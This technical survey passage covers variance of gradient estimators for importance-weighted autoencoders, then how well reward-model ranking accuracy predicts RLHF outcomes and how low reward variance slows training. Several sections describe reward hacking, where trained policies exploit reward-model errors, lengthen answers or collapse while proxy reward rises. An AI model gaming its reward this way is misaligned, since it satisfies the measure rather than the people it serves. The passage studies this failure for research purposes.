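The score is computed with $z$ held fixed. For the ELBO its average is zero, so it adds only noise to the gradient estimate, and Roeder and colleagues dropped it. This takes one extra instruction in code, to block the gradient through the density's parameters.

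Suppose the posterior is a one-dimensional normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the inference network proposes $z=\mu+\varepsilon$, which has the right variance but may have the wrong mean. The path derivative with respect to $\mu$ is then exactly $-\mu$ for every sample, and the score is $\varepsilon$. The standard estimate, $-\mu-\varepsilon$, has a standard deviation of 1 even when $\mu=0$ and the proposal matches the posterior. Using the path derivative alone is called "sticking the landing" because, in general, it has no noise when the inference network matches the posterior exactly. When the match is not exact, dropping the score can increase the variance, because the score sometimes acts as a useful control variate.

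With more than one sample, dropping the score changes the objective. Sample $i$ has normalised weight $\tilde w_i = w_i/\sum_j w_j$, path derivative $g_i$ and score $s_i$. The standard gradient is now a sum of both parts weighted by $\tilde w_i$, and the score part no longer averages to zero because each $\tilde w_i$ depends on the same sample as the score it multiplies. Dropping the score therefore biases the estimate, although Roeder and colleagues conjectured that it did not, because it worked well in their experiments. In the example, the shortened estimate is $-\mu$ for every $K$, while the exact gradient of the bound shrinks as $1/K$.

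Tucker and colleagues kept the score term and rewrote it. For each sample, the term is a score-function gradient in which $\tilde w_i$ plays the part of the reward. A score-function gradient has the same average as a reparameterised one, so they differentiated $\tilde w_i$ through the sample instead:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde w_i\,s_i] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde w_i - \tilde w_i^2)\,g_i\big] .$$

Subtracting this from the path-derivative part cancels the terms in $\tilde w_i$ and leaves

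$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}_K = \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde w_1^2\,g_1 + \dots + \tilde w_K^2\,g_K\big] .$$

The doubly reparameterised gradient has the same average as the standard estimator, so the bound and its exact gradient are unchanged. In the standard estimator, two sums that do not shrink with $K$ nearly cancel, leaving a mean of order $1/K$, but their noise cancels less well. In the doubly reparameterised estimator, each term has a squared weight of order $1/K^2$. Adding $K$ such terms gives a mean of order $1/K$, but their nearly independent fluctuations add up only to order $\sqrt{K}/K^2 = K^{-3/2}$. The SNR therefore rises as $\sqrt{K}$.

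Tucker and colleagues gave an informal version of this argument, and Daudel and Roueff later proved the rate under stated conditions. Their large-$K$ formulas give the approximate values below for two normal distributions in 10 dimensions whose means differ by 0.2 in each dimension.

| $K$ | Exact gradient | Noise, standard | SNR, standard | Noise, doubly reparameterised | SNR, doubly reparameterised |
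|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.0047 | 0.16 | 0.030 | 0.00059 | 7.9 |
| 256 | 0.0012 | 0.078 | 0.015 | 0.000074 | 16 |
| 1,024 | 0.00029 | 0.039 | 0.0075 | 0.0000092 | 32 |

In this example, the doubly reparameterised gradient has no noise at $K=1$, so a rising SNR at large $K$ does not mean that a tight bound always gives a less noisy gradient than the ELBO.

Tucker and colleagues rebuilt Rainforth and colleagues' Gaussian model and found that the SNR of their new estimator rose with $K$. They then trained networks on MNIST and Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, and on predicting the bottom half of a digit from the top half. With $K=64$, the new estimator had lower variance and reached better test scores than the standard one, using the same amount of computation. The compared runs differ only in the estimator, so the results are direct evidence that the standard estimator was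 limiting IWAE's performance. They don't show whether $K=64$ is better than a smaller $K$ with a good estimator.

### A different divergence for the inference network

Reweighted wake-sleep, which Bornschein and Bengio introduced in 2014, avoids the vanishing gradient by no longer training both networks on the same bound. The generative network follows the same gradient as in IWAE, but the inference network minimises $\text{KL}(p_\theta(z|x)\,\|\,q_\phi(z|x))$, the reverse of the divergence in the ELBO. The reverse divergence averages the mismatch over the posterior, so it penalises neglected regions more heavily. In the earlier example with two equally likely hidden causes, cutting the second cause's share of proposals from 1% to 0.1% barely changes the ELBO's divergence but raises the reverse divergence from 1.61 to 2.76.

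Nobody can sample from the posterior directly, so the method reweights samples from the inference network. Its "wake" update for $\phi$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \tilde w_i\,\frac{\partial \log q_\phi(z_i|x)}{\partial \phi} ,$$

which raises the probability of samples with large weights. As $K$ grows, this approaches the gradient of a fixed divergence, which is not zero unless the inference network is already at an optimum. The noise falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$, so the SNR rises. At $K=1$, by contrast, the only normalised weight is 1 and the update is pure noise with mean zero. Small $K$ remains a problem in the two-cause example: with 1% proposals and $K=10$, about 90% of updates contain no sample of the second cause and push slightly the wrong way.

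When $K>1$, Roeder and colleagues' shortcut gives, on average, the importance-weighted gradient plus the wake update. The first term vanishes as $K$ grows, so for large $K$ the shortcut trains the inference network much as reweighted wake-sleep does.

That bias sometimes helped. On MNIST digit modelling, Tucker and colleagues got their best results from a doubly reparameterised wake update, with the shortcut slightly behind and the unbiased estimator of the importance-weighted gradient third. On predicting half a digit from the other half, the unbiased estimators did best, and reweighted wake-sleep became unstable late in training. They suspected this happened because its two updates do not optimise a single objective. How well the networks train therefore depends only partly on estimating the bound's gradient accurately, since following a different direction can help or hurt depending on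 the task.

### Bounds that stay loose

A milder change is to use a bound that never becomes fully tight. Daudel, Benton and colleagues (2022), in *Alpha-divergence Variational Inference Meets Importance Weighted Auto-Encoders*, studied the VR-IWAE bound, which raises each weight to a power before averaging:

$$\mathcal{L}_K^{(\alpha)} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^{1-\alpha}\right)\right], \qquad 0 \le \alpha < 1 .$$

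Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the importance-weighted bound, and letting $\alpha$ approach 1 gives the ELBO. For values in between, the power evens out the weights, so a single large weight dominates less. More samples still tighten the bound, but only up to the variational Rényi bound, which is below $\log p_\theta(x)$. For the weight that is 0.2 or 1.8 with equal probability, the bound with $\alpha=0.5$ never rises above −0.22, although the target is 0.

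The remaining gap depends on the inference network, so the exact gradient in $\phi$ generally approaches a nonzero value as $K$ grows. The SNR then rises as $\sqrt{K}$ even for the standard estimator. In the 10-dimensional example at $K=64$, the approximation of Daudel and Roueff gives an SNR of about 0.77 for $\alpha=0.5$, compared with 0.03 for $\alpha=0$. Double reparameterisation also helps. In Rainforth and colleagues' Gaussian model, it multiplies the large-$K$ SNR for $b$ by $4/\alpha$, or eight at $\alpha=0.5$.

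These rates are of little use when the weights are very uneven, which is common with many hidden dimensions. Daudel, Benton and colleagues found that in some high-dimensional models the VR-IWAE bound, including the case $\alpha=0$, improves little on the ELBO unless $K$ grows exponentially with the dimension. For two normal distributions in 100 dimensions whose means differ by 1 in each dimension, the leading $\sqrt{K}$ term for $\alpha=0.5$ reaches the SNR of a single sample only when $K$ is about $4\times10^{11}$. Below such thresholds the bound is barely tighter than the ELBO.

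Daudel and Roueff argue that the dimension matters only through the mismatch between the inference network and the posterior, which training can reduce. They suggest monitoring the effective sample size. If it falls towards 1, one can return to $K=1$ or raise $\alpha$.

### Discrete hidden causes

When the hidden causes are discrete, reparameterisation is impossible and the choice of control variate decides how the SNR behaves. The plain score-function estimator multiplies each sample's score by the logarithm of the average weight, and its variance generally grows in proportion to $K$. Mnih and Rezende's VIMCO (variational inference for Monte Carlo objectives) reduces it by giving each sample its own control variate. Sample $i$ receives the signal

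$$\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j\right) - \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\Big(f_{-i} + \sum_{j\ne i} w_j\Big)\right) ,$$

where $f_{-i}$ replaces the sample's own weight and depends only on the other samples. Subtracting the second logarithm leaves the mean of the gradient unchanged. Mnih and Rezende set $f_{-i}$ to the arithmetic or geometric mean of the other weights, a natural guess at the missing one.

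Daudel and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on score-function estimators, proved that both choices give an SNR that falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$. An expansion for large $K$ shows the cause. To first order, the signal for sample $i$ is $(w_i - f_{-i})/(KZ)$, where $Z$ is again $p_\theta(x)$. The full gradient has another term, because $q_\phi$ also appears inside the weights, and this contributes $-w_i/(KZ)$ times the same score. The two terms in $w_i$ cancel, leaving

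$$-\frac{1}{KZ}\sum_{i=1}^{K} f_{-i}\,\frac{\partial \log q_\phi(z_i|x)}{\partial \phi} ,$$

which has mean zero. It is pure noise of order $1/\sqrt{K}$, and setting $f_{-i}=0$ removes it.

Liévin and colleagues (2020) had arrived at that choice less formally in *Optimal Variance Control of the Score Function Gradient Estimator*. They called their family of methods OVIS, for optimal variance importance sampling. Daudel and colleagues proved that the variance of the version with $f_{-i}=0$ falls as $1/K^3$, so its SNR rises as $\sqrt{K}$, the same rate as for the doubly reparameterised gradient. They then adjusted $f_{-i}$ slightly so that, unlike with OVIS, the noise also disappears when the inference network matches the posterior.

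The improvement can be hard to see at practical sample sizes. Daudel and colleagues trained a sigmoid belief network, a model with binary hidden units, on MNIST and measured its gradients with up to 8,192 samples. Even then, the estimators that should separate in theory at $\alpha=0$ had not done so. Raising $\alpha$ strengthened the gradient and made the SNR rise steadily with $K$. Larger values of $\alpha$ also improved log-likelihood faster early in training, but runs with $\alpha=0.5$ and $0.7$ eventually overtook the run with $\alpha=0.9$.

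### The gradient that still vanishes

Estimators with a rising SNR exist for both continuous and discrete hidden causes, so Rainforth and colleagues' claim that the falling SNR inevitably harms learning is too strong as a statement about the bound. However, the exact gradient of the importance-weighted bound still shrinks as $1/K$, and a better estimator cannot enlarge it.

| Method for training $\phi$ | Exact gradient or target | Noise | SNR |
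|---|---|---|---|
| Importance-weighted bound, standard reparameterised gradient | $1/K$ | $1/\sqrt{K}$ | $1/\sqrt{K}$ |
| Importance-weighted bound, VIMCO with either mean | $1/K$ | $1/\sqrt{K}$ | $1/\sqrt{K}$ |
| Importance-weighted bound, doubly reparameterised gradient or OVIS | $1/K$ | $K^{-3/2}$ | $\sqrt{K}$ |
| VR-IWAE bound with $0<\alpha<1$, standard reparameterised gradient | constant | $1/\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$ |
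| Reweighted wake-sleep | constant | $1/\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$ |

A small gradient is easier to correct when the estimator has low noise. Multiplying the learning rate by $K$ restores the size of the update, and the noise still falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$. The noise would grow if the same correction were applied with the standard estimator. Adam makes much of this correction automatically because it divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes.

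Even so, a tighter bound with a less noisy gradient does not necessarily make training faster. In a one-dimensional Gaussian test with Adam and a fixed learning rate, Daudel and colleagues found that their low-noise estimators ended closer to the optimum with 10 samples than with 100. The inference network could match the posterior exactly, so tightening the bound could not improve the optimum.

The tighter bound helped more in a model of exchange-rate volatility, where a normal distribution approximated the posterior over three parameters. The value of $\alpha$ started large and fell to zero during training, so that the bound tightened as the fit improved. With 100 samples per iteration, the paper's best method needed 782 iterations on average, against 1,499 for the ELBO with a good control variate. The ELBO fit substantially underestimated the posterior's spread. Importance samples drawn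 from the tighter bound's final fit had an effective sample size of 49.6% of the number drawn, compared with 5% for the ELBO's.

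## What reward-model accuracy measures and how well it predicts RLHF results

Practitioners choose reward models largely by ranking accuracy, but experiments since 2024 have given conflicting results on how well it predicts the trained policy's performance.

### Ranking accuracy and what it leaves out

For a prompt $x$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over pairs of outputs, Razin and colleagues define the accuracy of a reward model as

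$$\text{acc}_{x,\mathcal{D}}(r_{\text{RM}}) = \Pr_{\{y,y'\}\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\text{sign}\big(r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)-r_{\text{RM}}(x,y')\big) = \text{sign}\big(r_{\text{G}}(x,y)-r_{\text{G}}(x,y')\big)\Big] .$$

A pair counts as correct if the same output scores higher under both rewards, or if the outputs tie under both. Accuracy over a set of prompts is the average of each prompt's accuracy.

Benchmarks estimate this quantity from labelled outputs. RewardBench, the most widely used one, pairs a preferred output with a rejected one, so guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by asking for the one correct output among four, so guessing scores 25%. A reward model that scored the correct output above each of the other three 90% of the time, independently, would pick it only 73% of the time.

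Since the definition uses only signs, changing the rewards without changing their order does not affect accuracy. Suppose a bad, a good and an excellent answer have ground-truth rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1, and the reward model gives them 0, 0.1 and 1. Its accuracy is 100%. A policy that always writes the good answer has an expected proxy reward of 0.1 and a ground-truth reward of 0.9. A policy that writes the excellent answer half the time and the bad one otherwise scores 0.5 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second would raise the proxy reward during training but make the answers worse on average. Both rewards are still highest for a policy that always writes the excellent answer.

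One part of RewardBench 2 does measure gaps between scores. It uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and gives credit when the margin between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. This tests the relative sizes of the gaps but not their overall scale.

Accuracy also depends on $\mathcal{D}$, and benchmark outputs rarely come from the policy being trained. For example, suppose a policy has four possible outputs and produces two of them 49% of the time each and the other two 1% of the time each. A reward model that misorders only one of the six pairs has an accuracy of 83% if every pair counts equally. On pairs of different outputs drawn from the policy, its accuracy is 8% if it misorders the two common outputs and above 99.9% if it misorders the two rare ones.

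Finally, accuracy counts every mistake equally, whereas optimisation pushes the policy towards the outputs with the highest rewards. Suppose a reward model ranks 1,000 outputs perfectly except that it places the worst one first. It gets 999 of 499,500 pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 99.8%, but a policy trained on it for long enough without a KL penalty will produce the worst output almost every time.

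### Choosing the best of N outputs

These omissions do not matter for best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws $N$ outputs for each prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this purpose, because it picks the candidate with the highest true reward. Only the order of the rewards affects the choice, whereas policy-gradient training also depends on the sizes of the gaps between them, which determine each output's advantage.

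Best-of-N also limits the damage from reward-model errors. It can only return an output that is among its $N$ samples, so it can raise an output's probability by a factor of at most $N$. If the policy writes an overrated output once in a million attempts, best-of-N with $N=16$ returns it at most 16 times in a million. Policy-gradient training has no such limit. Accuracy should therefore predict best-of-N results better than RLHF results, and two studies that tested both found that it does.

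### Correlations with trained policies

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than highly accurate ones. They trained the language models on a question-answering dataset to give relevant, factual and complete answers, using reward models built on Longformer, a network designed for long texts. Slow optimisation could explain the result, but so could reward hacking or measuring accuracy on a test set unlike the policy's outputs.

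Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the relationship in a controlled setting. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, randomly flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Every reward model took a turn as the ground truth with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 proxy–truth pairs. They optimised a policy against each reward model, using either best-of-N or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. For each pair they computed the share of the achievable improvement that the proxy delivered:

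$$\frac{J_{\text{G}}(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J_{\text{G}}(\pi_0)}{J_{\text{G}}(\pi_{\text{truth}})-J_{\text{G}}(\pi_0)} .$$

Here $J_{\text{G}}$ is the expected ground-truth reward, $\pi_0$ is the initial policy, and the other two policies come from optimising the proxy and the ground truth with the same settings.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. The ordinary correlation for PPO was 0.64, so accuracy accounted for about 41% of the variation. Proxies of similar accuracy could therefore give quite different results. The 90 pairs reuse the same ten reward models, so they carry less information than 90 independent experiments would.

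Wen and colleagues also varied the test outputs. When they drew them from the model they later optimised, the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO, so this did not help consistently. The quality of the outputs mattered more. The most informative tests compared high-ranking outputs with middling ones for PPO, and middling outputs with poor ones for best-of-N. PPO moves the policy further towards highly rewarded outputs, so mistakes near the top of the ranking harm it more.

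They also compared the results with a simple theory in which the proxy reward equals the ground truth plus independent noise, both normally distributed. In this theory, accuracy determines how much of a gain in proxy reward is real. At 75% accuracy, for example, the noise has the same variance as the ground truth, so selecting outputs for high proxy reward raises the ground truth by half as much as the proxy. Contrary to the theory, their reward models of similar accuracy differed considerably in how far the proxy reward exceeded the ground truth.

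In the same month, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with 12 metrics across 12 domains. To find out which metrics predict results, Frick, Li and colleagues trained language models with different reward models and collected crowdsourced human preferences between the resulting models. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) points out that this experiment used direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about policy-gradient training, in which the policy keeps producing new outputs for the reward model to score.

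### The plateau in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their best-of-16 results. The team then ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a fine-tuned version of the open model Tulu 3 8B. That policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. The table gives the range of scores for each group of reward models.

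| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model lineage as the policy, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same lineage, trained only on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

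In the first group, reward models whose benchmark scores differed by 19 points produced almost equally good policies after PPO, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores but barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for RLHF. They recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a base model related to the policy, instead of using the reward model itself.

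Across all 17 reward models, published RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results have a correlation of about 0.72. Without the worst reward model, which scored 6.1, the correlation drops to about 0.2. Within the first group it is slightly negative, though nine points are too few to distinguish that from zero. So accuracy separates terrible reward models from decent ones much better than it ranks the decent ones, and the correlation a study finds depends heavily on how many terrible ones it includes.

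For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint across several training settings, so the plateau could also hide differences in training speed and stability. A policy that reached 60 would get the same reported score even if it took twice as long as another policy or deteriorated afterwards.

Newer benchmarks are designed to correlate with the performance of trained policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models respect individual users' preferences, reports a higher correlation with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks.

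### Equal scores, opposite results

Lai and colleagues found an even sharper divergence in generative reward models, which are language models that write a comparison of two responses before choosing one. Two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had nearly equal accuracy: 74.1% and 74.7% on the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 87.9% and 88.5% on pairs from RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on human preferences from PPE.

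Each then provided the reward for PPO training of the same policy, Qwen3-8B, under the same settings. A response received +1 if the generative reward model ranked it above a fixed reference response and it was not much too long, and −1 otherwise. Reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B, the policy's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 59.1, but with RRM-32B the policy collapsed.

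One explanation, suggested by the written comparisons, is that a judge can choose the right response for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply to an upset user because it has bullet points. Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to check whether the reason behind each correct choice matched a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, the reason didn't match in 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40% of Qwen3-14B's, and the difference was similar on the other two benchmarks. A policy can learn to add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic, and a judge that relies on them is then no longer accurate.

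Across the reward models in the study, accuracy correlated with RLHF results at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. The share of cases where a model made the right choice and gave a reason matching the reference explanation correlated with those results at 0.92 to 0.96. The study covered only a handful of reward models, and their accuracy on HelpSteer3 ranged only from about 73% to 76%, a range narrow enough to weaken almost any correlation with accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and gave the verdicts, although its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 53 cases.

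A training experiment by Lai and colleagues adds stronger support. They trained one 14-billion-parameter judge to make the right choice and another to make the right choice for a matching reason. The policies trained with these judges averaged 59.4 and 61.7 respectively. Both judges were 65.7% accurate on PPE, but the second was more accurate on RewardBench 2 (92.0% against 88.1%), so better reasons may not explain the whole gain.

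*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in widely used models. It compared the reasons 19 language models gave for their choices with those of human experts. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose correctly about equally often, but o3-mini's reasons matched the experts' almost 50% less. In one example, the user wanted advertisements of no more than 100 characters. o3 checked the lengths, while o3-mini praised one response for its emoji and a heading that claimed the limit was respected.

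### Evidence that better scores help

The case for accuracy is stronger in Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, which describes how NVIDIA trained a family of reasoning models. They built reward models on four sizes of Qwen2.5, and RewardBench scores rose with size:

| Size of reward model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 92.0 |
| 14 billion | 93.2 |
| 32 billion | 93.6 |
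| 72 billion | 95.2 |

They then used each reward model to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy trained with the largest reward model did best on ArenaHard, a test of answers to difficult user requests, once scores were adjusted for length and formatting. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition was also about 3% higher than that of the policy trained with the smallest. In their experience, reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poorly aligned policies, but the highest-scoring reward model did not always produce the best policy. They suggest that score differences above about 90 do little to predict how a reward model will behave in training.

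This is good evidence for choosing a larger reward model but weaker evidence that accuracy is the reason, because size also changed how the reward models scored style. The 7-billion-parameter model gave higher rewards to longer answers, and policies trained on it raised their rewards partly by writing more. Response lengths stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model.

One result from the same work shows directly that the size of the gaps between rewards matters. Training with the smallest reward model tended to collapse, but a KL penalty and a different way of averaging the loss kept it stable for 550 steps. Standardising the rewards for each prompt and then squeezing them into the range from −1 to 1 with a tanh function extended stable training to 950 steps. Neither operation changes the order of the outputs for a prompt, so ranking accuracy was the same with and without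 them. The ArenaHard score rose from 48.7 to 50.8, although the style-adjusted score fell from 46.6 to 45.8. With the largest reward model and a different policy, training was stable without any of these measures.

### Sorting the failures by cause

A reward model with a good benchmark score can produce a poor policy because the benchmark tested the wrong outputs, the policy exploited errors in the reward, or the gradient was too weak. Each cause shows up differently during training.

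| Cause | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Proxy reward | Ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy measured on the wrong outputs | Low from the start | Rises | Rises little or falls |
| Reward hacking | Adequate at first, then falls | Keeps rising | Stalls or falls |
| Weak gradients | Can be perfect | Rises slowly | Rises slowly |

Only weak gradients are a failure of the optimisation signal. In the other two cases, training raises the surrogate, but the surrogate ranks outputs incorrectly. These two can also occur together, since a reward model that ranks the policy's outputs badly is easy to exploit.

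The two reward models that Malik and colleagues trained only on other prompts probably belong in the first row. They scored well on the benchmark but were relatively poor at choosing among the policy's own outputs in the best-of-16 test. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem at NVIDIA. RLHF often became unstable when it used prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, so they restricted it to prompts similar to that data. Of the reward models Razin and colleagues trained, the one most accurate on benchmark outputs was the least accurate on the policy's outputs. Wen and colleagues' mixed results with the policy's outputs suggest that this cause matters less when the benchmark is already similar to those outputs.

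The collapse under RRM-32B was reward hacking, since the training reward rose while the policy got worse. Weak gradients are also an unlikely explanation there, because with rewards of +1 and −1 the reward variance is $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's chance of earning +1, and this is small only when $p$ is near 0 or 1. The longer answers under NVIDIA's smallest reward model are also a form of hacking. Uniformly small gaps between rewards could not have weakened those updates, because GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation within each group.

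The results for the reward models built on Llama are harder to explain. These models were the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 outputs from the initial policy, so they evidently ranked its outputs well, at least on the test prompts. Yet after PPO training with them, the policy scored within about two points of where it started. The reward models may have given the policy's typical outputs nearly equal rewards, or the policy may have moved to outputs that they misjudged. The final scores fit both explanations, and a record of the proxy reward during training would help distinguish them.

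Label flipping, which Wen and colleagues used, cannot isolate the effect of weak gradients either, because it lowers accuracy as well as shrinking reward gaps. If annotators would always prefer one output to another and a fraction $\alpha$ of the labels is flipped, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry gap is $\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$. This gap is 2.2 when 10% of labels are flipped and 0.4 when 40% are. A less accurate reward model in this design therefore also tends to give a smaller gradient, unless the training method rescales the rewards.

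To isolate the effect of weak gradients, an experiment has to change only the gaps between rewards, not their ranking, and track both the proxy and the ground-truth reward. Razin and colleagues did this by compressing the gaps in a simulated ground-truth reward.

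## Low reward variance and the flat RLHF objective

Shrinking the gaps between the rewards of likely outputs slows training because the gradient of expected reward depends on those gaps. Razin and colleagues measure these gaps by the reward variance. They derive how this variance limits the speed of training and test the result on policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

### From reward variance to the gradient

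For one prompt, let $V$ be the policy's expected reward. The reward variance is

$$\text{Var}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-V)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big] ,$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent outputs. So it is half the average squared gap between the rewards of two sampled outputs. Outputs that the policy almost never writes barely count, however extreme their rewards.

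The link to the gradient is easiest to see in a tabular policy, which has a separate trainable number, or logit, $\theta_y$ for every possible output. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $\pi(y) = e^{\theta_y}/\sum_{y'} e^{\theta_{y'}}$. Raising $\theta_y$ slightly raises $\pi(y)$ at a rate of $\pi(y)(1-\pi(y))$ and lowers every other probability $\pi(y')$ at a rate of $\pi(y)\pi(y')$. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

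$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big) .$$

Each logit's gradient is the output's probability times its advantage. A logit therefore moves quickly only if its output is both likely and clearly better or worse than average. Summing the absolute values over all outputs gives the average distance of the reward from its mean, which never exceeds the standard deviation:

$$\sum_y \left|\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_y}\right| = \mathbb{E}\,\big|r(y)-V\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\text{Var}[r]} .$$

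The Euclidean norm of the gradient is at most this sum, so it is also at most the square root of the reward variance. With a KL penalty, the same bound holds with the penalised reward, $r(y)-\lambda\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, in place of $r(y)$. At the start of training, $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are identical, so the penalty is zero.

Real language models apply the softmax to one token at a time, and all tokens and prompts share the same network parameters. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper led by Razin, proved that a small reward variance makes the gradient vanish there as well. Razin and colleagues extended the result to the objective with a KL penalty. For one prompt, the length of the gradient is at most

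$$6\,M^{1/3}\,L\,G\;\text{Var}[r]^{1/3} ,$$

where $r$ is the penalised reward, $M$ is a limit on its absolute value, $L$ is the maximum output length in tokens, and $G$ measures how strongly the network's logits can respond to a small change in its parameters.

The cube root comes from splitting the outputs into those whose reward is within some distance $c$ of the mean and those further away. The near ones contribute at most $2LGc$ to the gradient. By Chebyshev's inequality, the far ones have total probability at most $\text{Var}[r]/c^2$, so they contribute at most $4MLG\,\text{Var}[r]/c^2$. Setting $c=(M\,\text{Var}[r])^{1/3}$ makes both contributions proportional to the cube root of the variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 lowers the upper bound on the gradient by a factor of 10, compared with about 32 for a tabular policy.

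*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* shows that the gradient also vanishes under PPO when a prompt's reward variance is low. Adam does not fix this, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch. A prompt with low reward variance still contributes almost nothing compared with the other prompts in that batch.

### How long training must take

A small initial gradient does not prove that training is slow, since the gradient could grow quickly once the policy starts to move. Razin and colleagues' Theorem 1 rules this out. It assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, and it covers any policy that generates tokens through a softmax. Under these conditions, the time until the expected reward for a given prompt has risen by a fixed amount $\gamma$ is at least of order

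$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{S}}\big[\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)}[r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3} .$$

Variance here means the variance of the proxy reward under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. The theorem applies to increases in any reward function, including the ground truth, and holds however accurate the proxy reward is.

The proof also shows that the reward variance grows at a rate of at most $24L^2G^2\,\text{Var}^{4/3}$. A variance that starts low therefore stays low for a time of order $\text{Var}^{-1/3}$, and the parameters cannot move far during that time.

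Theorem 1 describes how training time scales but does not predict its actual length, because the full bound divides by $8L^2G^2$, and $8L^2$ alone is about 2 million for outputs of 512 tokens. $G$ is the network's maximum sensitivity during training, so a network whose sensitivity grew a great deal could in theory escape the slowdown. Razin and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on their experiments to argue that it doesn't happen in practice.

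The theorem also works in only one direction, because high reward variance does not guarantee fast training. *MMR1* (2025) gives a partial converse for REINFORCE, a lower bound on the expected improvement that is proportional to the prompt's reward variance. But the bound applies to improvement in the training reward, which may not be the ground truth. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that the variance can also collapse later, as the policy settles on a mediocre output, so low initial variance is not the only cause of slow training.

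Theorems 2 and 3 compare reward models, which requires proving that training with one of them is fast. This is much harder than proving that training is slow, so both theorems cover only tabular policies.

Theorem 2 states that, for any initial policy, training with some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to raise the ground-truth reward by $\gamma$, while training with some almost completely inaccurate one takes a time of order $1/\pi(y^\gamma)$. Here $y^\gamma$ is an output whose ground-truth reward exceeds the initial average by more than $\gamma$, and $\pi(y^\gamma)$ is its initial probability. With 1,000 possible outputs, the inaccurate reward model's accuracy is at most 0.2%.

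In the proof, the accurate reward model ranks all outputs correctly but gives them nearly equal rewards. The inaccurate one gives $y^\gamma$ a reward of 1 and all other outputs rewards close to zero, in the wrong order. A more general version of the theorem allows almost any accuracy for either reward model, so accuracy is not itself harmful. At nearly every level of accuracy, some reward models train the policy quickly and others train it slowly.

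The inaccurate reward model still ranks an excellent output first. Training that counts as "fast" can also be hopelessly long, taking a time of order $10^{40}$ if a language model writes one particular answer with probability $10^{-40}$. A tabular policy has to learn about each output separately, whereas a network that raises the probability of one good answer usually raises that of similar answers too. Theorem 2 proves that accuracy alone can't guarantee fast training, but it doesn't give a realistic training time for a language model.

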